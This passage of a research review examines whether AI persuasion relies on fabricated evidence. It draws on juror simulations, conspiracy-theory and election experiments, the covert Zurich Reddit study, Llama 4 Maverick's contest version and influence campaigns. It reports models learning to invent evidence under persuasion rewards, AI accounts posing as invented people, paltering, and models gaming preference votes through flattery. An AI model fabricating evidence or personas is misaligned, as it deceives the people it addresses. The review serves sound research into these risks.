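A perfect Bayesian has weights a and b equal to 1. If such a juror starts with a 10% belief in guilt, the initial odds are 1 to 9, and evidence that favours guilt by 9 to 1 raises that belief to 50%. A juror who gives evidence less weight, with a at 0.5, multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 9 and ends at 25%. The researchers estimated these weights from real verdicts and put them in the receiver's prompt. These receivers matched the verdicts better than receivers given only a description of a person.

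This makes the juror's caution more realistic, but the juror still can't check whether a handwritten note exists. A simulation needs a defence lawyer, access to the records or some chance that a lie will come out later to make that possible. The same paper found that senders trained against a mixture of receivers moved beliefs further on new cases than senders trained only against perfect Bayesians. Based on case studies, it attributes the gain to better use of real evidence, such as anticipating counterarguments. A more varied audience may therefore reward legitimate skill as well.

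There is some direct evidence that training against simulated audiences can make a model more persuasive to people. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions from their Llama model, one written before and one after training on the simulated audience's thoughts. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result of 55.9%. But training had raised the number of misleading pitches only from about 23 to 27 in 1,024, so invented details can explain very little of that preference. The experiment supports using simulated customers to test sales copy, but it doesn't show that people reward fabrication. El and Zou didn't run a test with people for elections or social media.

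Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated jurors may not respond as people do. Their study is strong evidence that a model will learn to fabricate if a trusting audience rewards it, but it only weakly indicates how often people would believe the fabrications. Researchers could show the trained prosecutor's arguments to human jurors, giving only some of them the evidence list, to measure how much of its advantage remains when jurors can check its claims.

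In some markets, the real audience may be a language model. El and Zou describe shopping assistants that read product descriptions and buy on a person's behalf. A seller could train against a very similar assistant, and whether the simulation resembles a human buyer would no longer matter. An assistant that accepts every product description as true would reward an invented feature just as the simulated juror rewarded an invented confession.

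## Experiments that vary the use of facts and falsehoods

Simulated jurors reward invented evidence if they accept every exhibit as real. People may be harder to fool. To test this without training a model, researchers can tell a model what kind of evidence it may use, have it argue with people, and measure how much their opinions change. Because only the instructions vary, these experiments show how people respond to invented evidence, but not how much of it a model would learn to invent.

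The results may mean that falsehood gives a persuader an advantage, because a made-up study can have exactly the finding the persuader needs. They may also mean that honest persuasion works nearly as well, and that false claims only accompany answers that persuade because they are detailed, relevant and confident.

### Permission to invent evidence

In 2024, Anthropic compared how persuasive three generations of its Claude models were. Each model wrote arguments in response to four prompts, one of which, called "Deceptive", allowed it to make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources. The study covered 28 topics and 3,832 participants, as Axios reported in *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024). Anthropic scored each model by averaging its results across the four prompts, but the deceptive prompt produced the most persuasive arguments, according to Timm, Talele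 and Haimes (2025) in *Tailored Truths*.

This result favours the first reading, but the deceptive prompt both permitted lying and directed the model towards facts, figures and sources, whereas another prompt asked for logical reasoning. Readers may have responded to the extra detail, and true detail might have worked just as well.

Timm and colleagues tested fabricated statistics in debates between people and GPT-4o-mini. The 33 participants each took part in four debates and read two written arguments, for a total of 198 interactions. They rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7 before and after each interaction. In one type of debate, the model was instructed to use realistic-looking statistics with sources, and to fabricate them if no real ones existed. These debates moved opinion by 0.82 points, compared with 0.78 for debates without the instruction. Each figure has a margin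 of error of about 0.45, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction.

A more elaborate version moved opinion by 1.15 points. One copy of the model studied the participant's personality and background, a second invented statistics to suit that participant, and a third wrote the reply. In a debate about moderating social media, the second copy invented a survey by the "Digital Safety Institute", in which 62% of users believed moderation leads to healthier discussion. Timm and colleagues infer that well-targeted fabrications can be highly persuasive. But this version also used personal details and private planning, and its margin of error overlaps with those of the other versions. None of the debates was limited to genuine statistics, so the study can't separate the effect of inventing statistics from the effect of using them.

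Hackenburg and colleagues also found no gain from telling a model to fabricate, although their instruction barely changed its accuracy.

### Removing facts from conversations with voters

Another approach is to tell the model not to use facts. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models argue for one of two leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). In Canada and Poland, some participants talked to a model instructed to avoid facts and evidence.

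Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. The effect here is the difference in final preference between participants whose model supported one candidate and those whose model supported the other, adjusted for initial preference.

| Election | Participants | Ordinary persuasion | Without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

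The two models moved people in opposite directions, each by only about half the gap, so these figures are not directly comparable to effects measured against a control group.

Instructing the model not to use facts reduced its persuasive effect by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. Evidence, or at least the appearance of it, clearly matters to people. But the instruction removed true and false claims together, and a model arguing about policy without facts may also sound evasive.

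The same experiments roughly test whether false claims help. The models were told to stay factual but made substantially more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study. If false claims helped, the models supporting those candidates should have won more votes. The next table gives the increase in the share of participants who would vote for each candidate, compared with participants whose model supported the opponent.

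| Election | Candidate with more accurate support | Candidate with less accurate support |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris, 3.1 percentage points | Trump, 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney, 8.4 | Poilievre, 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski, 9.5 | Nawrocki, 6.3 |

The less accurate side did better only in Canada, and the confidence intervals overlap in all three countries. The comparison is loose because some candidates are easier to argue for than others, but it gives no sign that inaccuracy helped. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

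### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Election claims are hard to sort into true and false conclusions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, chose conspiracy theories because most of them are false. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could take part. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. A fact-checking program judged 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

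The first study used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had fine-tuned not to refuse requests. The second used the ordinary version. In both studies, the model was allowed to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. In the third study, the ordinary version was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The program scored the models' checkable claims from 0 to 100 and counted those below 40 as false.

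| Model and instruction | Arguing for the theory: false claims | Rise in belief | Arguing against it: false claims | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without refusals, may invent | 26.5% | 13.6 points | 11.8% | 12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, may invent | 22.8% | 11.9 | 4.5% | 12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, must be accurate | 5.9% | 4.6 | 4.0% | 11.0 |

When the model could invent evidence, it was on average about as good at promoting theories as at refuting them, and the difference was not significant in either of the first two studies. But refutation more often produced large changes of mind. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

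There was no control group, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in people who talked to a model about something unrelated. The close match between the two effects depends on the assumption that belief would not have changed on its own. If it had risen by 1 point on its own, the true effects in the first study would be 12.6 points for promotion and 13.1 for refutation, making refutation the larger effect. A drift that small would not change the basic finding that the model could move people either way.

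Participants showed no sign of noticing that the case for a theory contained more false claims than the case against it. In the first study, they rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and reported learning more new information from them (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). Their trust in AI also rose slightly more after the case for the theory than after the case against it.

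### The instruction to be accurate

Requiring accuracy cut the model's success at promoting theories by more than half, but did not significantly reduce its success at refuting them. This is the best evidence in these studies that false claims can help a persuader. Part of the fall has another cause, though. In 14.8% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. If x is the average rise in the remaining 85.2%, then

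0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55,

which makes x about 7.8 points. The instruction lowered the rise in belief from 11.9 to 4.6 points, a loss of 7.3. About 4 of those points come from weaker persuasion in conversations where the model did as it was told, and about 3 from conversations where it didn't. Costello and colleagues write that the instruction worked largely by making the model argue against the theory, but on these figures weaker persuasion mattered at least as much. They do report that the compliant conversations kept only 64% of the effect that the ordinary model had in the second study.

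The loss of about 4 points cannot be attributed to the false claims alone, because the researchers withdrew the permission to invent and also told the model to pursue accuracy and persuasion together, which may have made it argue more cautiously. The model still used almost as much information, with the number of relevant checkable claims per conversation, averaged over both sides, falling only from 12.6 to 12.0. The third study also drew a younger sample (48 years old on average, against 59), and the researchers had not preregistered it separately. The effect of refutation stayed steady, which makes it less likely that the younger sample explains the result.

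Even under the instruction, the model raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. It could do so by paltering, which means using true facts to suggest a false conclusion. For example, a model arguing that lower speed limits make streets more dangerous could truthfully report that casualties rose in one town after it lowered its limits, and leave out that they rose everywhere that year.

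In the second study, where the model was free to lie, the most accurate quarter of its conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the overall average. In the first study, the most accurate quarter raised it by 10.7 points, compared with 13.6 overall. These figures support the second reading, but accuracy was left to the model in each conversation. It may have kept to the facts when a theory had many suggestive facts in its favour and invented them when it had few. If so, the comparison understates how much the inventions helped.

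The fourth study gave several commercial models from different developers permission to invent. Three of them usually argued for the theory when told to.

| Model | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16.1 | 25.3 |

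Claude made the smallest share of false claims and persuaded the most, while Gemini made the largest share and persuaded the least. This doesn't establish that false claims reduce persuasion, because the three models differ in many other ways. But the order would be surprising if persuasiveness came mainly from making false claims.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

A quiz with known answers gives a clearer measure, because a persuader either raises or lowers the number of correct answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten questions with two options each. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.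 Human persuaders earned money each time the other person chose the answer they had argued for. Searching the web was not allowed.

The first study had 1,242 participants, including the persuaders. A follow-up with different questions tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model.

| Persuader | Correct when working alone | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
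|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 12.2 when it argued for right ones. Accuracy had far more room to fall than to rise, since people working alone got only 29.8% of answers wrong, so the larger drop doesn't by itself show that falsehood has an advantage. Claude corrected 12.2 / 29.8, or 41%, of the answers that would have been wrong, and made wrong 15.1 / 70.2, or 22%, of the answers that would have been right. The same calculation gives 34% and 23% for DeepSeek, and 26% and 11% for the paid humans.

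On this measure, all three persuaders did better with the truth. Some of that advantage may arise because quiz takers probably guessed on many of the questions they got wrong, and a guess is easier to change than a firm belief. The paper also reports that people followed Claude's truthful advice 88.6% of the time, although with two options this figure should match the share of correct answers, which was 82.4%. Using the higher figure would only widen the gap in favour of truth.

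Claude's advantage over the paid humans was larger when it argued for wrong answers. People followed its misleading advice 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the humans' advice. To look for an explanation, Liu and colleagues compared how the persuaders wrote. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. Claude also used more words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", which accounted statistically for about 1.5 points of its overall 7.6-point advantage. The analysis did not check whether individual claims were true, so the effect attributed to confident wording may come from something the researchers did not measure, such as invented facts.

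### Why the conclusion matters

The conspiracy studies suggest that lying helps most when the conclusion is false. Suppose a model makes 12 claims in a conversation, and that each strong claim moves belief by 1 point and each weak one by 0.4. If the conclusion is true, the model can find 12 strong true claims and move belief by 12 points, so inventing more evidence gains it nothing. If the conclusion is false, the model may find only 4 strong claims that are true, such as real but misleading statistics. With 8 weak claims to fill the gap, an honest model moves belief by

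4 × 1 + 8 × 0.4 = 7.2 points,

while a model that invents 8 strong claims still gets 12. These numbers are made up to resemble the results for ordinary GPT-4o, but they show how both readings can be right. Honest persuasion matches dishonest persuasion where good evidence exists, and falls behind where it doesn't.

The example also implies that fabrication could help a model argue for a true conclusion that lacks good evidence. For instance, there may be few studies of speed limits in small villages, even if lower limits do save lives there. Fabrication could also help a model that lacks information about the existing studies. Costello and colleagues tested neither case, because a model has plenty of material for refuting a well-known conspiracy theory.

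### Checking and correction

People in these studies could do little to check a claim. An invented survey might make the model less persuasive if they could look up the Digital Safety Institute.

The quiz gives some idea of this drawback, because people sometimes knew the answer. When Claude argued for wrong answers, its success rate fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, but when it argued for right answers the decline was not significant. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They followed Claude's advice 72.6% of the time before this happened and 60.5% afterwards. Among people who had the same experience with a human persuader, this rate hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the fall just reflects how sceptical these quiz takers were.

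Suppose an invented claim raises a model's success on one question by 10 points, and a reader who catches it becomes 12 points less likely to follow the model on each of the next five questions. The invention then increases the model's total success only if the chance of being caught is below 10/60, or about 17%. The later loss affects an assistant that people consult every day, but not a fraudster who needs to persuade someone only once. A developer who rewards each answer separately would not include that loss in the assistant's training.

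People may also be more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe. In the fourth conspiracy study, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. When the models argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for a theory, that share rose by at most 8.8 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Participants did not publish the posts, so the study measured only their stated intentions.

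Costello and colleagues also tested whether people would abandon a false belief after a correction. Once a model had promoted a theory, participants read that the model might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and rebutted each false claim. One participant's belief in the theory that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation and fell to 10 after the correction.

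On average, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first study and 15.4 in the second, leaving people 5.8 and 3.2 points below where they had started. People who had heard only the case against a theory ended lower still, about 12 or 13 points below their starting belief. In the fourth study, participants received the correction whichever side the model had argued. It reversed the effect of arguments for a theory and preserved the effect of arguments against one, so people did not simply reject everything an AI had told them.

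These were close to ideal conditions for a correction. The correction came within minutes, an outside authority admitted the deception, and the correcting model had a full record of what to rebut. Someone who reads about an invented study and repeats it weeks later gets none of this help. After the correction, the researchers measured belief in the theory as a whole, not belief in specific invented facts.

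### From instructions to training

The conspiracy studies suggest that a reward for changing minds may even favour invented evidence if a model has to defend whatever position it is assigned. When arguing for false positions, GPT-4o shifted people's beliefs about 4 points more if it was free to invent evidence, and training on belief change could reinforce that difference. The incentive could grow or shrink during training, since a model might learn to invent more convincing evidence or to use true facts better.

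Accuracy can also fall without any reward for persuasion. FAR.AI fine-tuned GPT-4o to stop refusing requests. When this version argued against conspiracy theories, 11.8% of its claims were false, compared with 4.5% for ordinary GPT-4o, but it was no more persuasive than the ordinary version. The two versions talked to separately recruited groups, and the fine-tuned one wrote about a third less, so the fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

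Training can also make a model less willing to mislead. GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last conspiracy study, was allowed to invent claims just as the others were, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points. Its safeguards came from OpenAI, not from the researchers' instructions, but the study can't show which part of OpenAI's work produced them.

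The instruction to be accurate worked on a model that had not been trained to persuade, but a similar instruction did not stop Wei and colleagues' courtroom models from learning to fabricate.

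## What deployed systems show

Volunteers in an experiment know they are taking part in research. To find out what happens when people don't know, or when a company trains a model for its own purposes, we have to look outside such experiments. A case shows the full risk if someone trained a model to be persuasive, the model did persuade people, and it used fabricated evidence.

Three cases are close enough to this risk to assess. Starting in November 2024, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-generated comments on a Reddit forum. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the released one did well in a public contest between models. AI developers have also reported covert influence campaigns that used their products.

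| Case | Training for persuasive success | Persuasive effect | Invented support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit test | Yes, in one of three treatments | Some posters said their view had changed | Yes, in the form of personal histories |
| Maverick's contest version | For users' votes, not for changes of belief | Not measured | Not counted |
| Influence campaigns | None found | Not measured | Fake personas, but no count of invented evidence |

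### The Reddit test

On ChangeMyView, the person who posts an opinion awards a "delta" to any comment that shifts it. The Zurich team replied to 1,061 posts there over four months without disclosing that AI had written the comments. According to the team's unsigned abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the models saw only the post. In the personalised one, they also saw the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's earlier posts. In the third, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on past comments that had won deltas wrote the replies.

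The third treatment is persuasion training in the sense used here, because the model learned to imitate comments that had changed minds. All three treatments also used best-of-n selection, in which a judge model picked one of 16 generated replies to each post through a knockout tournament.

| Author of the comments | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised models | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
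| Generic models | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Model fine-tuned on winning comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The fine-tuned model won deltas three times as often as human users, but only about half as often as the models without this training. It trailed the generic models by 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points if the three groups were of equal size, so the gap is only just distinguishable from chance. The generic and personalised replies also came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, so the gap may reflect the choice of model as well as the fine-tuning. Still, the result agrees with the British trials, where imitating successful conversations brought little or no gain.

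The comparison with human users is weaker because people choose which posts to answer, while a filter selected posts for the AI accounts. The team also excluded every post that had since disappeared from the forum, which was more than half of them, leaving 478. If none of the missing posts would have earned a delta, and they were spread evenly across the treatments, the rates would drop to about 8%, 8% and 4%. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas overall, also about 8%.

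A delta is a weaker measure than the before-and-after ratings in the trials. It shows that someone who had invited counterarguments acknowledged some shift in perspective, but not how large the shift was or whether it lasted.

### Invented lives as evidence

*META* (2025), the forum moderators' announcement in the AI Incident Database, lists some of the identities that the AI accounts had assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

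A language model has no childhood, job or medical history. When it supports an argument with a personal experience, that experience is fabricated, even if a real person has lived through the same thing. Fact-checkers can therefore identify the fabrication from the first-person claim alone, whereas they have to search for a cited study before they can suspect that it doesn't exist.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. They found that 42.9% claimed an identity, such as a profession or a past trauma, to gain credibility. Some of these claims were ordinary. One account that claimed to work in tech added, "I've met construction workers who can break down complex social issues".

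References to outside sources, such as laws and research reports, appeared in 74.8% of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed did not record whether these sources existed, so the 42.9% figure is best read as a minimum for comments with invented support, subject to coding errors. A Llama model did the labelling, and the researchers found no systematic mistakes when they reviewed 100 of its identity labels.

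Human users seem to argue differently. In earlier studies of the forum, most of their counterarguments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on personal experience than on outside sources. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare human and AI comments from the same threads, so some of the difference may come from the choice of posts.

Fine-tuning on winning comments could itself teach a model to invent personal identities, because it would learn to copy phrases like "as a nurse," which may be true of the person who wrote them but can't be true of the model. This would be a clear example of learning the form of evidence without its content. The released archive doesn't identify the treatment behind each comment, so nobody can use it to test whether the fine-tuned model invented more than the others. Jaidka and Ahmed did not examine whether comments with invented identities won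 more deltas.

The Zurich team reviewed every comment before posting it, to make sure that none was harmful or unethical. The invented histories passed that review.

### Why the team withdrew the work

The team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after collecting the data, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that a university ethics committee had warned a year earlier that the study was "exceptionally challenging", and had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The moderators also objected that the team had switched from arguments based on values to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting the committee again.

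The university at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal, though it gave the principal investigator a formal warning. After Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, the team decided not to publish. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university later pointed out that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began.

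The team therefore withdrew the work because of how it had treated people, not because anyone had shown the results to be wrong. But no journal reviewed the results, and the only account of them is a short abstract the team wrote before disclosing the experiment.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the voters

LMArena, a public website, ranks models by the votes of users, who put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. In April 2025, the version of Meta's Maverick model that had earned a high rank there turned out to differ from the one Meta had released. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena described the ranked version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests.

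heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labelled the model "experimental" and that LMArena did not forbid customised versions. A Meta vice-president denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmarks, which is a different accusation from tuning it to please voters. LMArena did not explain in its statement how Meta customised the model, so we can't tell whether Meta used preference pairs, a reward model or something else.

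The two versions wrote very differently. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a model judge which of two answers showed more of a given trait. They then calculated

strength = κ × relevance,

where κ is the agreement beyond chance between these judgements and another set of choices, such as users' votes, and relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge could pick one answer. The result runs from −1 to 1. When they compared the contest version of Maverick with the public one, it scored 0.97 for being more verbose and 0.92 for being more complimentary. A score of 0.97 means that the contest version was the wordier one in at least 97% of the comparisons.

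The accuracy of the answers is much less clear. One critic who read the published contests describes, on the blog thezvi, replies of over 1,000 words to simple questions and wrong answers that beat correct ones, but these are selected examples. A brief search found no count of false claims or invented sources in the published contests.

Findeis and colleagues found that LMArena votes in general tended to go to answers with more structured formatting (strength 0.17), verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11) and confident statements (0.10), and slightly away from answers that admitted uncertainty (−0.05). Strength depends partly on how often the two answers differ in a trait, so these figures don't establish that voters care more about length than truth. One answer is nearly always longer, so a strength of 0.16 means the longer one wins about 58% of the time. If one answer is more correct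 in only 40% of pairs, a strength of 0.11 means voters choose the more correct one in 64% of those pairs.

The label "more correct" also came from a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. If an invented study misled Gemini, it would label the answer that cited the study as more correct.

Voters with more knowledge may be less impressed by length. In another dataset, where several people judged the same pairs, the strength for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 for two experts, 0.37 for both non-experts, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The experts still clearly favoured longer answers, and a developer who replaced them with GPT-4 Turbo would have got judgments that favoured length even more.

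### What the style correction removes

LMArena had introduced a correction for style before Maverick arrived. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, adjusts the ranking for the length of answers and for formatting such as headings and bold type. In simplified form, the corrected model of a vote is

P(A beats B) = σ(q_A − q_B + γd),

where q_A and q_B are the qualities of the two models, d is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is how much voters reward that difference. Without the last term, this is the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO.

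Suppose model A wins 60% of its contests with model B, which corresponds to a total of 0.41 inside the brackets. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of this, the difference in quality accounts for only 0.11, and A would win about 53% of contests between answers of equal length.

The correction made a visible difference. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, according to Arena, as the site now calls itself. The contest version of Maverick fell from second place to fifth, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports. A later correction added emoji and the emotional tone of answers, and Maverick lost rank under that one as well, according to LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

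The public version ranked only 32nd, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. If these ranks are comparable, length and formatting explain only part of the gap between the two versions. The rest could be due to flattery, better answers, more convincing mistakes or a mixture.

A correction for style can't detect invented evidence because the formula has no term for truth. If a made-up study wins more votes than its length would explain, the extra votes still raise the model's corrected score as if they reflected quality. The correction can also remove credit from answers that are long because they are thorough. LMArena's operators acknowledge that their analysis of tone is observational and may miss other causes.

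Maverick therefore illustrates training for approval well but persuasion poorly, because a voter may have had no opinion on the subject beforehand.

### Influence campaigns

Developers' misuse reports show what people have tried to do with language models. OpenAI announced in 2024 that it had stopped five deceptive campaigns. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, such reports describe generated comments and fake personas, in campaigns that sometimes failed to gain an audience. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts and to decide when each should comment, like or share. Anthropic reported how widely the accounts engaged with real users, which does not measure whether those users believed the content.

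A brief search found no developer report from 2025 or 2026 that documents a model tuned for persuasion or measures a campaign's effect on people's beliefs. This fits AISI's statement that there is little evidence of malicious persuasion at scale.

These reports are unlikely to reveal such a model even if one exists. A developer can see the requests that reach its own service, but not what someone does with a downloaded model. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) argues that covert operators have good reason to avoid hosted models, because the provider could discover their aims and cut them off. It suggests this may be why no confirmed state actor had run a "significant" operation with hosted models.

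Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody is running a campaign with a tuned model, and that developers' reports would reveal such a campaign 10% of the time. If she reads the reports and finds nothing, she should lower her estimate only to 0.45 / 0.95, or 47%.

Olejnik tested whether a campaign could run without a hosted model. He gave four small models eight political personas, such as an aggressive and sarcastic far-right commenter, and had them reply to 180 ChangeMyView discussions. One of the four also graded all 11,520 replies, including its own. Everything ran on ordinary hardware. The models kept to their personas well, and their replies became more extreme when they answered a counterargument.

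He controlled the models with instructions and did not train them to persuade. The judge graded how well replies fitted the persona, and no human reader took part. The experiment supports the claim that a small group could automate writing propaganda, but it did not measure whether the propaganda would convince anyone or contain invented evidence.

### What developers test

Developers have run their own persuasion tests, including with discussions from ChangeMyView. OpenAI used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions and so did not need to post there, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). In industry tests of this type, according to Olejnik, human raters score the persuasiveness of the models' replies against a human baseline. Such ratings don't measure whether the replies change anyone's opinion.

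AI developers treat persuasion differently in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they look for before releasing a model. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through usage rules and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

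Developers also publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. These tests often measure factual accuracy, but on different questions from those used to measure persuasiveness. A model could do well on the accuracy questions and still invent studies when it has to defend a position. A brief search found no system card that reports both the persuasiveness and the accuracy of the same answers, although a developer could fact-check the answers from its persuasion tests without recruiting more people.

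Outside researchers have also tested whether a model will try to persuade at all. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, asked leading models to argue for 600 claims, from harmless opinions to serious crimes, in conversations with a simulated user. Many of the models complied even on harmful subjects. GPT-4o refused on 10% to 40% of the plainly harmful claims, but almost never refused after the researchers fine-tuned it to ignore its safeguards.

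Kowal and colleagues sent their results to Google and later reported that the newest version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less willing than earlier versions to argue for extreme positions. Their test counts attempts to persuade, regardless of whether the model uses real evidence or invents it.
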